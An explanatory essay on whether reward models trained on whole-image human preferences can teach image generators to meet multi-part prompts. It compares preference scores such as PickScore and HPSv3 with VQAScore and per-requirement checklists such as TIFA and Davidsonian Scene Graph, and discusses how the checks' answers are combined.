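# Can whole-output human preferences teach models to satisfy compositional specifications?

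## Specifications, whole-output preferences and reward models

A compositional specification is a request with several requirements that must all be met at once. For example, if a user asks a text-to-image generator for "two red cups to the left of a blue bowl", an image with the cups to the right of the bowl fails, even though it contains every object the user named. Developers commonly train such generators, and the language models behind chatbots, on human preferences. People compare two complete outputs for the same request and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give outputs scores that agree with those picks. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a generator to get every part of a specification right, since people don't have to say which part determined their choice.

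### Six requirements, and what binds them

The request about the cups has six requirements: two, red, cups, left of, blue and bowl. This count follows the rule in *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests image generators on prompts with three to ten requirements, called atoms. The words "a" and "and" don't count as atoms, so "three pink pigs" has three and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five.

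The cups and the bowl are object requirements. "Red" and "blue" are attribute requirements, which also include shape and texture. "Two" is a count requirement, and "left of" is a relation requirement. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, divides relations further into positions on the flat picture ("on the left of"), positions in depth ("behind") and interactions such as holding or watching.

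Now take an image of two blue cups to the left of a red bowl.

| Requirement | Is the feature somewhere in the image? | Does it belong to the right thing? |
|---|---|---|
| two | yes | yes |
| red | yes | no, the bowl is red |
| cups | yes | yes |
| left of | yes | yes |
| blue | yes | no, the cups are blue |
| bowl | yes | yes |

A checker that only looks for features passes this image on all six requirements. A checker that also tests binding, the assignment of each attribute, count or role to the right object, passes it on only four. Generators do make binding errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair, for which a model may draw yellow curtains and a blue chair. Relations can go wrong in the same way because they have roles. Swapping the two nouns in "a girl on the left of a horse" changes the picture described without changing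 which words are used. The benchmark deliberately includes such swapped pairs.

To say what it means to satisfy the whole specification, let $e_i(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it does not. The specification is a conjunction, so the verdict on the image is a product:

$$S(x) = e_1(x) \times e_2(x) \times \dots \times e_6(x)$$

Kamath and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if every atom is correct, so one zero makes the whole product zero. The image with the swapped colours therefore scores four sixths when its requirements are scored separately, but zero for the prompt as a whole. A conjunction does not allow compensation, where a high score on one quality makes up for a violated requirement, so beautiful lighting cannot offset the swapped colours.

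Even with a checklist, labellers have to interpret some requirements, so they need shared conventions. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), two people independently judged the same images for 55 prompts and agreed on 50. On the other five, they disagreed about how to read a colour or a count, and they resolved this by agreeing on written rules. A checklist does at least make it possible to see where labellers disagree.

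### From a choice between two images to a score

Preference data come from much looser judgments. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The dataset holds more than 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, two images and a label.

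Other datasets rely on recruited annotators. In *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), between 9 and 19 people judged each pair of images, after a qualifying test in which they had to get at least 16 of 20 pairs right. The annotators weighed aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence in a single choice, and the researchers imposed no fixed standard of acceptance because they regard preference as subjective. Of these pairs, they trained only on those with an agreement measure above 95%. That filter removes a lot of noise, but annotators who agree on which image is better overall can still have different reasons for choosing it.

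Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some interfaces record the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced it to a binary label before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen output is often incorrect, since it only had to beat an alternative that may also be wrong. Suppose a user asks for the two red cups and gets one picture of three red cups beside a blue bowl and another of a green mug. If the user picks the cups, that picture receives the same label a perfect one would have. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images in a pair often differ in style, visual flaws and correctness at once, so a model can predict many choices from appearance alone.

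The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that each output has a single number, its reward $r$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the odds of the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If image A has a reward of 2.0 and image B a reward of 0.9, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 75%. With equal rewards it is 50%.

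In training, the choices are known and the rewards have to be learned. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns $r$. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the person picked A and 1.39 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap between the two rewards after a pick of A and narrows it after a pick of B. The image reward models PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 learned from human choices in broadly this way.

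*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on the type of generator that most of these experiments use, shows that reducing this loss matches the model's predicted win rates to the human ones. If three people in four prefer A to B, the best gap between the two reward scores is about 1.1, whether those three noticed that B had the colours swapped or just liked the light in A. Only comparisons across many other pairs could tell the two explanations apart.

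Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.9 fit the data exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.9, since only the difference enters the formula. Because both images in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant added to both rewards can differ between prompts. Comparisons therefore don't establish a reward above which an image meets its specification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

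### Selecting and training with the score

The simpler use of a reward model leaves the generator alone. In best-of-n selection, the generator draws $n$ images for the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_1, \dots, x_n} r(x_i, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. The method needs no further training of the generator, but every request takes about $n$ times as much computing. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds of computing for one image and 28.7 seconds for best-of-16. The method can also only return an image that the generator produced, so if all sixteen candidates have the wrong colours, the result will too.

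Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator draws images, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. Left unchecked, this can carry the generator far from anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve less trust. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the original model:

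$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the images that the generator $p_\theta$ produces. The KL divergence measures how far the generator's distribution over images has moved from that of the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the generator before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

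The ideal solution multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the original generator drew images A and B from before, whose rewards differ by 1.1, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained generator draws A three times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it draws A about 60,000 times as often. A modest preference in the data can therefore become a near-certainty in the output, which is a serious problem if A is the more attractive image with a red bowl rather than the correct one.

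Training uses compute only once. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of training save as much compute as they use, compared with best-of-16, after about 134,000 prompts. Neither procedure needs an absolute standard, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the image best-of-n picks nor the optimum for reinforcement learning. Both procedures can also use scores from sources other than preferences.

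### Preferences, whole-prompt questions and separate checks

Discussions of "holistic" reward often conflate two signals that have little in common except that each gives a whole image a single score. The first is the score from a reward model trained on preferences. The second, VQAScore, comes from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. VQAScore is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt, such as "two red cups to the left of a blue bowl". It needs no preference data and judges the image against its prompt, without comparing it to a second image.

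The wording of the question matters a little, but the model's training data matters more. Su and colleagues ask "Is this a good image of" the prompt, and "good" arguably lets the image's appearance affect the answer. In one experiment, they kept the question but trained the "yes" probabilities on human preference pairs, which makes the result a preference-trained reward model with the same interface.

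Some evaluation methods split a specification into parts and check each one separately. *GenEval* (2023), by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, uses an object detector to check each element of the prompt, then passes or fails the image as a whole. TIFA uses a language model to write questions about the parts of the prompt and a vision-language model to answer them, then reports the share answered as expected. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with *GenEval 2*, uses one question per requirement and averages the probabilities of the correct answers.

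Whether splitting the prompt enforces a conjunction depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose the checker gives the image with the swapped colours a probability of 0.95 for each of the four satisfied requirements and 0.05 for each of the two colours. The ordinary average is 0.65, which is fairly high for an image that fails. The geometric average, which Kamath and colleagues use to estimate whether an image satisfies the whole prompt, is 0.36, and the plain product is 0.002. Averaging separate checks therefore also lets satisfied requirements compensate for failed ones.

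People can supply any of these signals, so "human feedback" can mean more than whole-output preference. In one study, Kamath and colleagues asked annotators whether an image matched its prompt, and asked about quality separately to help keep the two judgments apart. In a second study, they gave annotators a checklist with one box per requirement.

Bhatnagar's experiment shows how much the choice of signal can affect accuracy. On 398 prompts, a single image from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct 41.2% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 images raised that to 46.5% with PickScore and to 58.8% with a whole-prompt question to an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. Perfect selection would have reached 75.6%, so both methods often failed to select a correct image when there was one. On the 258 prompts whose objects *GenEval*'s detector could recognise, selection using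 separate checks by that detector reached 43.2%, compared with 46.0% for the whole-prompt question and 31.7% for PickScore.

These figures do not isolate the effect of preference data. PickScore dates from 2023 and builds on CLIP, an older and weaker kind of model that matches images to captions. CLIPScore, which uses such a model without preference training, scored 47.2% over all prompts, about the same as PickScore. Part of the gap between PickScore and the vision-language model must therefore come from the underlying model, not the signal. The detector's result is harder to dismiss, because one of the two automatic judges of correctness applied *GenEval*'s own rules. That should have favoured the detector, but the whole-prompt question still did slightly better.

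### What "enough information" would mean

A score enforces a specification if it ranks every image that meets all the requirements above every image that breaks at least one, among the images the generator can produce for that prompt. With such a score, best-of-n returns a correct image whenever the batch contains one. Even a dull image with the right colours must score higher than a gorgeous image with the wrong ones. Some users would prefer the gorgeous image, so a reward model could predict their preferences perfectly and still not enforce the specification.

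The question is whether the whole-output preferences people actually give contain enough information to fit a score that meets this condition. A single choice between two images carries at most one bit, while a checklist of six requirements distinguishes 64 patterns of pass and fail for one image. But developers collect hundreds of thousands of choices, and many weak signals can add up to a precise one. This works only if people's choices change when an image fails a single requirement and everything else stays the same, and if the fitted score separates the effect of that failure from the other things people like about an image.

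## The case that whole-output judgments are enough

Several research groups have trained reward models on increasingly large sets of human comparisons, expecting people's choices to contain enough information to teach faithfulness to the prompt as well as beauty and realism. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) listed wrong numbers, attributes and relationships first among the faults that human feedback should help to fix. They doubted that better architectures and pre-training data alone could fix these faults.

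### The datasets

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts written by real users and hired trained annotators to judge four to nine images per prompt. The annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt and its fidelity, ticked any problems from a short list, and then ranked the images from best to worst. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

PickScore was trained on judgments from users of the Pick-a-Pic web application, who judged images for their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of images to nine generators plus real photographs, and used ChatGPT to rewrite users' prompts, which often contained contradictory style words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* that a single overall score hides why people prefer an image.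 Their annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality, and their model, MPS, predicts all four judgments. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added 57,759 high-quality photographs to represent quality that generators had not reached.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Who chose | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 | trained annotators | BLIP |
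| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 | 4,375 users of the application | CLIP |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 | a team of 57 contractors | CLIP |
| MPS (2024) | 918,315 | a crowdsourced team of 198 | CLIP |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters |

BLIP is an older model similar to CLIP. Su and colleagues note that UnifiedReward, a newer reward model, writes its judgments in words.

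### Faults that no checklist names

Suppose a generator draws two red cups to the left of a blue bowl, but the cups hover above the table and one handle runs into the bowl. Almost anyone would reject the image, even though it meets all six requirements. A person who compares whole images can penalise any fault they notice, including those that the writer of a checklist didn't think of.

The guide that Xu and colleagues gave their annotators includes requirements that no user would think to write in a prompt: Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils, not their hands. Anatomical faults were common in 2023, when the annotators marked about 21% of images, on average across prompt types, as having distorted, missing or extra body parts.

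Every checklist could include general questions about anatomy, and the annotators' form did have a box for body problems. But someone has to anticipate each kind of fault, and generators will keep producing new ones. This is a strong argument against using a checklist of the prompt's requirements as the only measure of quality. It is a much weaker argument that choices between whole outputs enforce those requirements, because a rater who notices that the cups are floating must also notice, and care, that there are three instead of the number requested.

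### How much each fault matters

A checklist also needs weights. Someone has to decide whether a wrong colour is as bad as a missing object, and most checklists count every item equally. Choices between whole outputs reveal the weights without anyone stating them, at least if the right people are choosing. Kirstain and colleagues argue that the right people are the users, because a prompt is an incomplete record of what its author wanted, and a paid annotator sees only the prompt.

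PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. (Guessing scores above 50% because ties earn partial credit.) The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the users had in mind. The test set had only 500 pairs, so PickScore's lead over the experts amounts to about a dozen pairs.

Other researchers judged about half of the labels on the same 500 pairs to be incorrect, according to the supplement to *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*. Kirstain and colleagues could reply that an outsider can't tell whether a user clicked carelessly or liked something the prompt left out. That is a fair defence of the data as a record of what users want, but not as a basis for a reward model that has to enforce the prompt as written.

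Paid annotators follow instructions that partly decide in advance how much each quality counts. Xu and colleagues told theirs that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than the match to the prompt. Wu and colleagues told theirs to rank a clearly better-looking image first even if the other matches the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when the two look about equally good. In their guide's example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", an image with elf ears instead of horns ranks above one that is blurry and badly deformed. So in these datasets a violated requirement often lowers an image's ranking less than a serious visual flaw does, whereas a specification doesn't let good looks make up for a missed requirement. A defender of whole-output judgments can blame the instructions and write different ones, and I think nothing in the method prevents that.

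Individual raters are also inconsistent, but this worries the model builders less. Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed on 78.1% of the pairs in their test set, while HPSv2 reached 83.3% accuracy there. They say this is because the model learns an average over many annotators, which can predict people's choices better than any one person does. By the same logic, wrong counts would lower an image's average score even if only some raters noticed them.

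### Whole scenes and single scores

Requirements also interact. One of the prompts in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark discussed below, is "three white seagulls flying over a blue lake". A simple checklist might ask whether there are three seagulls, whether any are white, and whether any are flying over a blue lake. An image with one white seagull on a rock and two grey ones flying over a blue lake passes all three questions but doesn't match the prompt. A more specific question, such as "Are all three seagulls white?", would catch this. But the more carefully each question specifies which properties belong to which objects, the more of the prompt it has to repeat, and at some point it is simpler to ask about the whole prompt.

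A single score can also represent a strict conjunction. Take the all-or-nothing verdict $S(x)$ from the previous section, let $a(x)$ rate the looks of image $x$ from 0 to 1, and define the score

$$r(x) = 5\,S(x) + a(x)$$

Every correct image scores at least 5 and every incorrect one at most 1, so looks only decide between images that are equally correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choosing by this score would pick a dull correct image over a beautiful incorrect one at least 98% of the time. A large enough network that takes the image and prompt together as input could in principle learn this scoring function, or any other, but whether it does depends on the choices it is trained on.

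Some early evidence suggested that ordinary preference data had taught a model about individual requirements. *DPOK* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning for image generators, built pairs of images from people's yes-or-no feedback and used them to test ImageReward, a model trained on only 136,892 comparisons. ImageReward gave the higher score to the image people favoured in 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, 80% for location, 74% for count and 80% for composition, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are respectable for so few comparisons, but the first three categories had between 29 and 41 prompts each, and the images in a pair could also differ in ways other than the requirement being tested.

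### VQAScore and GenAI-Bench

The best evidence that a single judgment of the whole output can work comes from a method that uses no preferences. For *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues collected the 1,600 GenAI-Bench prompts from designers who regularly use image generators. About half the prompts involve only objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The other half, which they call advanced, also require counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning, as in "four elephants, no giraffes".

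VQAScore inserts the entire prompt into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability of "Yes", so two images that would both get a "yes" can still receive different scores and be ranked.

Li and colleagues then tested how well different scores select images. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL each generated nine images for each of 800 prompts, and three annotators rated how well every image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average rating rises when each score is used to pick one of the nine images, compared with a random pick.

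| Score used to pick | DALL-E 3, all prompts | DALL-E 3, advanced | SD XL, all prompts | SD XL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| PickScore | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| ImageReward | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| HPSv2 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| The annotators' own ratings | +0.57 | +0.71 | +0.64 | +0.67 |

Li and colleagues describe VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other methods. Compared with PickScore, it was almost four times as effective for DALL-E 3 and 1.7 times as effective for Stable Diffusion XL. The advantage also depended on the difficulty of the prompt and the number of candidates. On DALL-E 3's basic prompts, both methods gained 0.09, and with only three candidates from Stable Diffusion XL, VQAScore gained 0.14 and PickScore 0.12. VQAScore achieved only about two fifths of the gain possible with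 the annotators' own ratings. It miscounted large groups of objects, missed small details, and misread ambiguous phrases, for instance taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

Still, a single question about the whole prompt clearly improved the images, with the largest gains on the prompts that need the most reasoning. This supports whole-output *judgment*. The model behind VQAScore was trained on 558,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of visual question answering, which pair questions about images with known answers. Many questions in such datasets concern a single object, colour or number. The model may be good at judging whole prompts because its training so often tested one fact at a time, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on preferences would have taught it the same skill.

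### Better pairs

The supplement gives three possible reasons why the preference-trained models did worse: CLIP and similar base models tend to capture which words a prompt contains but not how they fit together, the preference datasets may have too few compositional prompts, and the labels can be noisy or subjective. None of these is an objection to comparisons themselves. Pick-a-Pic includes prompts like "female portrait photo", which specify almost no relationships between objects and attributes, so choosing between such portraits will not teach a model to put the right colour on the right cup, however many choices people make.

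This leads to the revised view that preferences are enough if someone chooses the pairs well, for example by writing prompts with many requirements and comparing images that look about equally good. Wu and colleagues instruct annotators to rely on the prompt in this situation, which would favour the specification.

Su and colleagues go further and remove the difference in looks altogether. Their CrossPairs keep the image fixed and compare two prompts, one that describes it correctly and one that doesn't. Write the reward as $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a$ depends only on the image and $m$ on how well the image matches prompt $c$. For an ordinary pair of images, the difference in reward is

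$$a(x_1) - a(x_2) + m(x_1,c) - m(x_2,c)$$

and the model can often predict the choice from the first two terms alone. For one image with two prompts, $a(x)$ cancels and only $m(x,c_1) - m(x,c_2)$ remains, so the model has to learn the match. Su and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary human preferences and report better selection of images for compositional prompts.

This keeps the pairwise format and the single score but gives up much of the original claim. The labels in CrossPairs come from existing datasets in which the correct description is already known, so nobody expresses a preference between whole outputs. The wrong description usually changes one thing, such as a colour, a count or a direction. Comparisons between well-matched images would be closer to the original idea, but they need people who reliably pick the image that meets the specification.

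### What the view predicts

Xu and colleagues expected more annotations and a stronger base model to improve ImageReward. In their tests, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training prompts raised its accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.1% to 65.1%. Ma and colleagues later trained different base models on the HPSv3 data and got accuracies of 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version. But the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than CLIP on three older test sets, so switching to a vision-language model did not by itself improve accuracy on every test set.

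All of these figures measure agreement with people's overall choices, and a model can improve that agreement by learning more about looks. If whole-output preferences teach compositional specifications, more comparisons should also raise accuracy on binding, counts and relations in tests where looks don't reveal the answer, and stronger base models should raise it further. A vision-language model should also be at least as good at these judgments after preference training as before. If the revised view is right instead, a modest number of well-chosen pairs should help more than a million ordinary ones.

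## The case for checking each requirement separately

Researchers who favour separate checks think that any single learned score for a whole image fails to show which requirements the image meets. Suppose a prompt asks for two red cups to the left of a blue bowl, and a reward model scores two images at 7.1 and 7.3. The first image shows two blue cups to the left of a red bowl. Nobody could tell from the scores that its colours are swapped, or whether the second image is correct or only prettier. These researchers would check the cups, the bowl, the number of cups, each colour and the position one at a time.

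### What a single score leaves out

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *AlphaGRPO*. They generated two images for "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", one wrong and one right, and had a vision-language model rate each from 0 to 10. Both ratings were 0.848 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then asked the same model "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" The probability of "Yes" was 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the right one. This is only one pair, and because the question repeats nearly the whole prompt, the example is better evidence for asking yes-or-no questions than for splitting prompts up. VQAScore might have separated the two images just as well.

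A single score also lets good lighting in an image make up for the wrong number of objects. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare images without knowing which generator made them. They still consider such votes a poor guide to whether an image includes every requested object, because requirements specific to one prompt appear so rarely in the data.

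An image generator's popularity with Arena's users can differ from how faithfully it follows prompts. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading generators on 310 difficult prompts from the site, with about 30 yes-or-no questions per prompt. Recraft V4, 29th in the users' ranking, came fourth of the 11 with 78.7% of requirements met. Hunyuan Image 3.0, ranked 15th by users, came tenth with 60.9%. The researchers call the public ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness, which seems a little harsh because the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.65 and the same three generators lead both. Users also vote on all kinds of prompts, so part of the difference may come from the prompts and not from what voters care about.

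I find the argument about auditing more convincing. Anyone can look at an image and say whether the cups are red, but a developer who doubts a score of 7.1 has nothing to check it against, because nobody can say what the right score would have been. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer 1,029 such questions about 126 images, which let them separate the generators' mistakes from the checker's. With the vision-language model they recommend, the checker was at fault in fewer than a quarter of the failed checks.

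Checklist scores aren't absolute either. When Ban and colleagues had a different language model write the questions for their 310 prompts, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, although none moved more than one place in the ranking. With checklists, though, a developer can compare the two sets of questions to see why the scores fell.

### From a prompt to a list of questions

TIFA made the procedure automatic. GPT-3, the language model that Hu and colleagues used, picks out the elements of the prompt, assigns each to one of 12 categories such as colour or counting, and writes two questions about it. For "two" in the prompt about the cups, these might be "Are there two cups?" and the multiple-choice question "How many cups are there?" Another language model then answers every question from the prompt's text alone, and the procedure drops any question on which the two models disagree.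 In a sample of 1,000 questions that passed this filter, people found only 7 unreasonable. A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

On 800 images, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of faithfulness, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The comparison probably favors TIFA, because Hu and colleagues told annotators to base each rating on how many elements of the prompt were missing or misrepresented, which is close to what TIFA counts.

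*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found several faults in the questions such methods produce. A "no" to "Is there a red cup?" could mean that there is no cup or that the cup is some other colour. Two questions about the same fact give that fact double weight. A vision-language model may also answer that an image contains no cup and then that the cup is red.

Their solution borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into propositions too simple to divide further. A language model first writes the prompt as a list of tuples, then turns each tuple into a question, and then records which questions depend on which. For the running example, the result would look like this:

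| Requirement | Tuple | Question | Ask only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| cups | (cups) | Are there cups? | |
| bowl | (bowl) | Is there a bowl? | |
| two | (cups, two) | Are there two cups? | there are cups |
| red | (cups, red) | Are the cups red? | there are cups |
| blue | (bowl, blue) | Is the bowl blue? | there is a bowl |
| left of | (left of, cups, bowl) | Are the cups to the left of the bowl? | there are cups and a bowl |

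The tuples handle binding because "red" never appears without the object it describes, so the image with the swapped colours fails both colour questions. Pairing each attribute with its object also weakens the objection that precise questions repeat the prompt, because "Are the seagulls white?" concerns all three birds but repeats only two words.

The dependencies matter when an object is missing. Suppose an image shows two red apples, instead of two red cups, to the left of a blue bowl. A careless checker might answer no to the question about cups and yes to everything else, for a score of five sixths. Ban and colleagues give zero to every question that depends on a failed one, so the image would also fail on "two", "red" and "left of" and score two sixths. A missing object then lowers the score much more than a wrong colour does. That seems reasonable to me, but it is a decision about weights,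 and the defenders of whole-output judgments said someone would have to make it.

On 30 prompts, three experts judged 96.5% of the scene-graph questions to be about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4%. When PaLI, a large vision-language model from Google, answered the questions, the scene-graph scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's. With another model, InstructBLIP, the correlation was 0.44, slightly below TIFA's 0.46, so better questions evidently don't always make up for a model that is worse at interpreting images.

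### Answering the questions

Some methods check each requirement with an object detector. As Kamath and colleagues describe the method in *GenEval*, a detector trained to recognise a fixed set of objects draws a box around each one it finds. The program masks out the background, and CLIP identifies the colour of the object in each box. To check a relation such as "left of", the program compares the boxes' coordinates. This process is easy to inspect, but it works only for objects and relations that someone has programmed in. Most later methods use vision-language models because they accept any question.

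The wording of a question can add requirements that the prompt doesn't contain. For "five black teddy bears", *LatentUM* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about existence, number and colour. Its existence question allows a "yes" only if the teddy bear is clearly visible, complete, not partly hidden and free of visual flaws. Five bears in a pile would be a natural picture for that prompt, but some of them could fail because other bears partly hide them.

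A model can check each requirement separately within a single call. When Ban and colleagues sent all the questions about an image in one request, the answers matched those from individual requests 93.8% of the time and were slightly more accurate.

### How finely to split

The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) from Zhang and colleagues splits human judgment into only a few broad dimensions. Annotators rated each dimension from 1 to 5, and their instructions grouped counts, attributes, positions and missing or extra objects under one dimension, how well the image matched the prompt. If a prompt asked for two cups of different colours, an image with three cups and one with the colours swapped might get the same rating, and a developer would know only that the image didn't fully match the prompt.

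Even this coarse split recovered information that overall scores lose. MPS agreed with the annotators' judgments of prompt match on 83.9% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for ImageReward, 73.9% for HPSv2 and 70.9% for PickScore. The ordinary CLIP score, which involves no preference training, agreed on 82.7%. PickScore also builds on CLIP, so training on overall preferences may have made it less sensitive to the prompt. But PickScore was also trained on different people's choices and wasn't trained to predict this rating, which could also explain its lower agreement.

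In MPS, the model receives a list of words that specifies which dimension to score, such as "quantity" and "position" for prompt match. Adding a filter that uses these words to select the relevant parts of the prompt raised accuracy on prompt match from 73.0% to 83.9%, while accuracy on overall preference stayed at about 74%. So a model can predict overall choices about as well with or without the information needed to check a specification.

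*T2I-FineEval* (Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) splits the image as well as the prompt. A detector draws a box around each object and each pair of objects. A vision-language model answers each question drawn from the prompt for every suitable box, and the method keeps the highest probability of "yes" across those boxes. These answers make up half the score, and general questions about the whole image make up the rest.

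The resulting score had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings across six generators, compared with 0.49 for DA-Score, which applies its questions to the whole image, and 0.35 for TIFA. For spatial relations, however, a detector with simple rules did better, at 0.50 against 0.45. Keeping the highest answer from any box also looks risky for binding. When the colours are swapped, the box around the red bowl could produce a confident "yes" to "Are the cups red?" if the model responds more strongly to the colour than to the object.

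Checking each requirement separately doesn't catch the floating cups from the previous section, because they meet all six requirements. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang and colleagues add questions about eight aspects of visual quality, such as texture and whether shapes are complete. They also replace vague questions with ones about visible evidence, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?". But someone still has to think of the aspects in advance, and hot coffee doesn't always give off visible steam.

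In their post-training recipe, Ban and colleagues add questions about things the user didn't ask for, such as extra objects in a minimalist image. They use these questions only when a language model classifies the prompt as calling for strict adherence, since adding flowers to an Impressionist country road is a legitimate choice. The recipe also keeps a preference-trained reward for general appearance. I think the most defensible version of the view uses separate checks for what the prompt says and preferences for the faults and qualities that nobody can list.

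Other work tries to combine the two more closely. RubricRL (Feng et al., 2025) puts requirements and realism in one checklist written for each prompt, and AutoRubric-T2I learns from preference data how much weight to give each rule.

### Combining the answers

Six answers still have to become one score. Suppose a checker gives image A a probability of 0.95 on five requirements and 0.10 on the sixth, perhaps because the bowl is red. Image B gets 0.80 on all six. B is the better bet for a user who needs everything to be right, since A almost certainly has a mistake. With $p_i$ as the probability for requirement $i$, the common rules give:

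| Rule | Formula | Image A | Image B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{6}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.808 | 0.800 | A |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/6}$ | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.08 | 0.26 | B |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.10 | 0.80 | B |

A scores higher than B only under the arithmetic mean. Each of A's five strong answers is 0.15 higher than B's, for a total of 0.75, which is slightly more than the 0.70 that A loses on the bowl.

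If the probabilities are accurate and independent, their product is the chance that the image meets the whole specification, which is 8% for A and 26% for B. Independence is doubtful, because a blurry picture makes every answer less certain. Even without independence, the chance of meeting the whole specification cannot exceed the lowest of the six probabilities, which is 10% for A and 80% for B.

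The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product, so both rank images in the same order for a given list of questions. Taking the root makes scores easier to compare between short and long prompts. Both rules can still favor an image with a weak answer. An image with five requirements at 1.00 and one at 0.30 has a product of 0.30 and would beat B. B would win under the minimum, but the minimum depends only on the worst answer, so an image with one fault can get the same score as an image with six.

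The arithmetic mean is less harmful when the answers are yes or no. If the checker rounds every probability, A gets five sixths and B gets six sixths, so TIFA's original scoring chooses B. If every answer is correct, averaging always ranks a fully correct image above an incorrect one, which is enough for best-of-n selection.

Averages can still mislead in training. One generator might always meet exactly five of the six requirements, while another meets all six 80% of the time and none the rest of the time. The first would get the higher average reward, 0.83 against 0.80, even though it never produces a correct image.

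Developers have a good reason to accept this risk. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each image with others generated for the same prompt. If none of those images is fully correct, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from the batch. Averaging across requirements still gives a higher reward to an image that meets five of them than to one that meets two.

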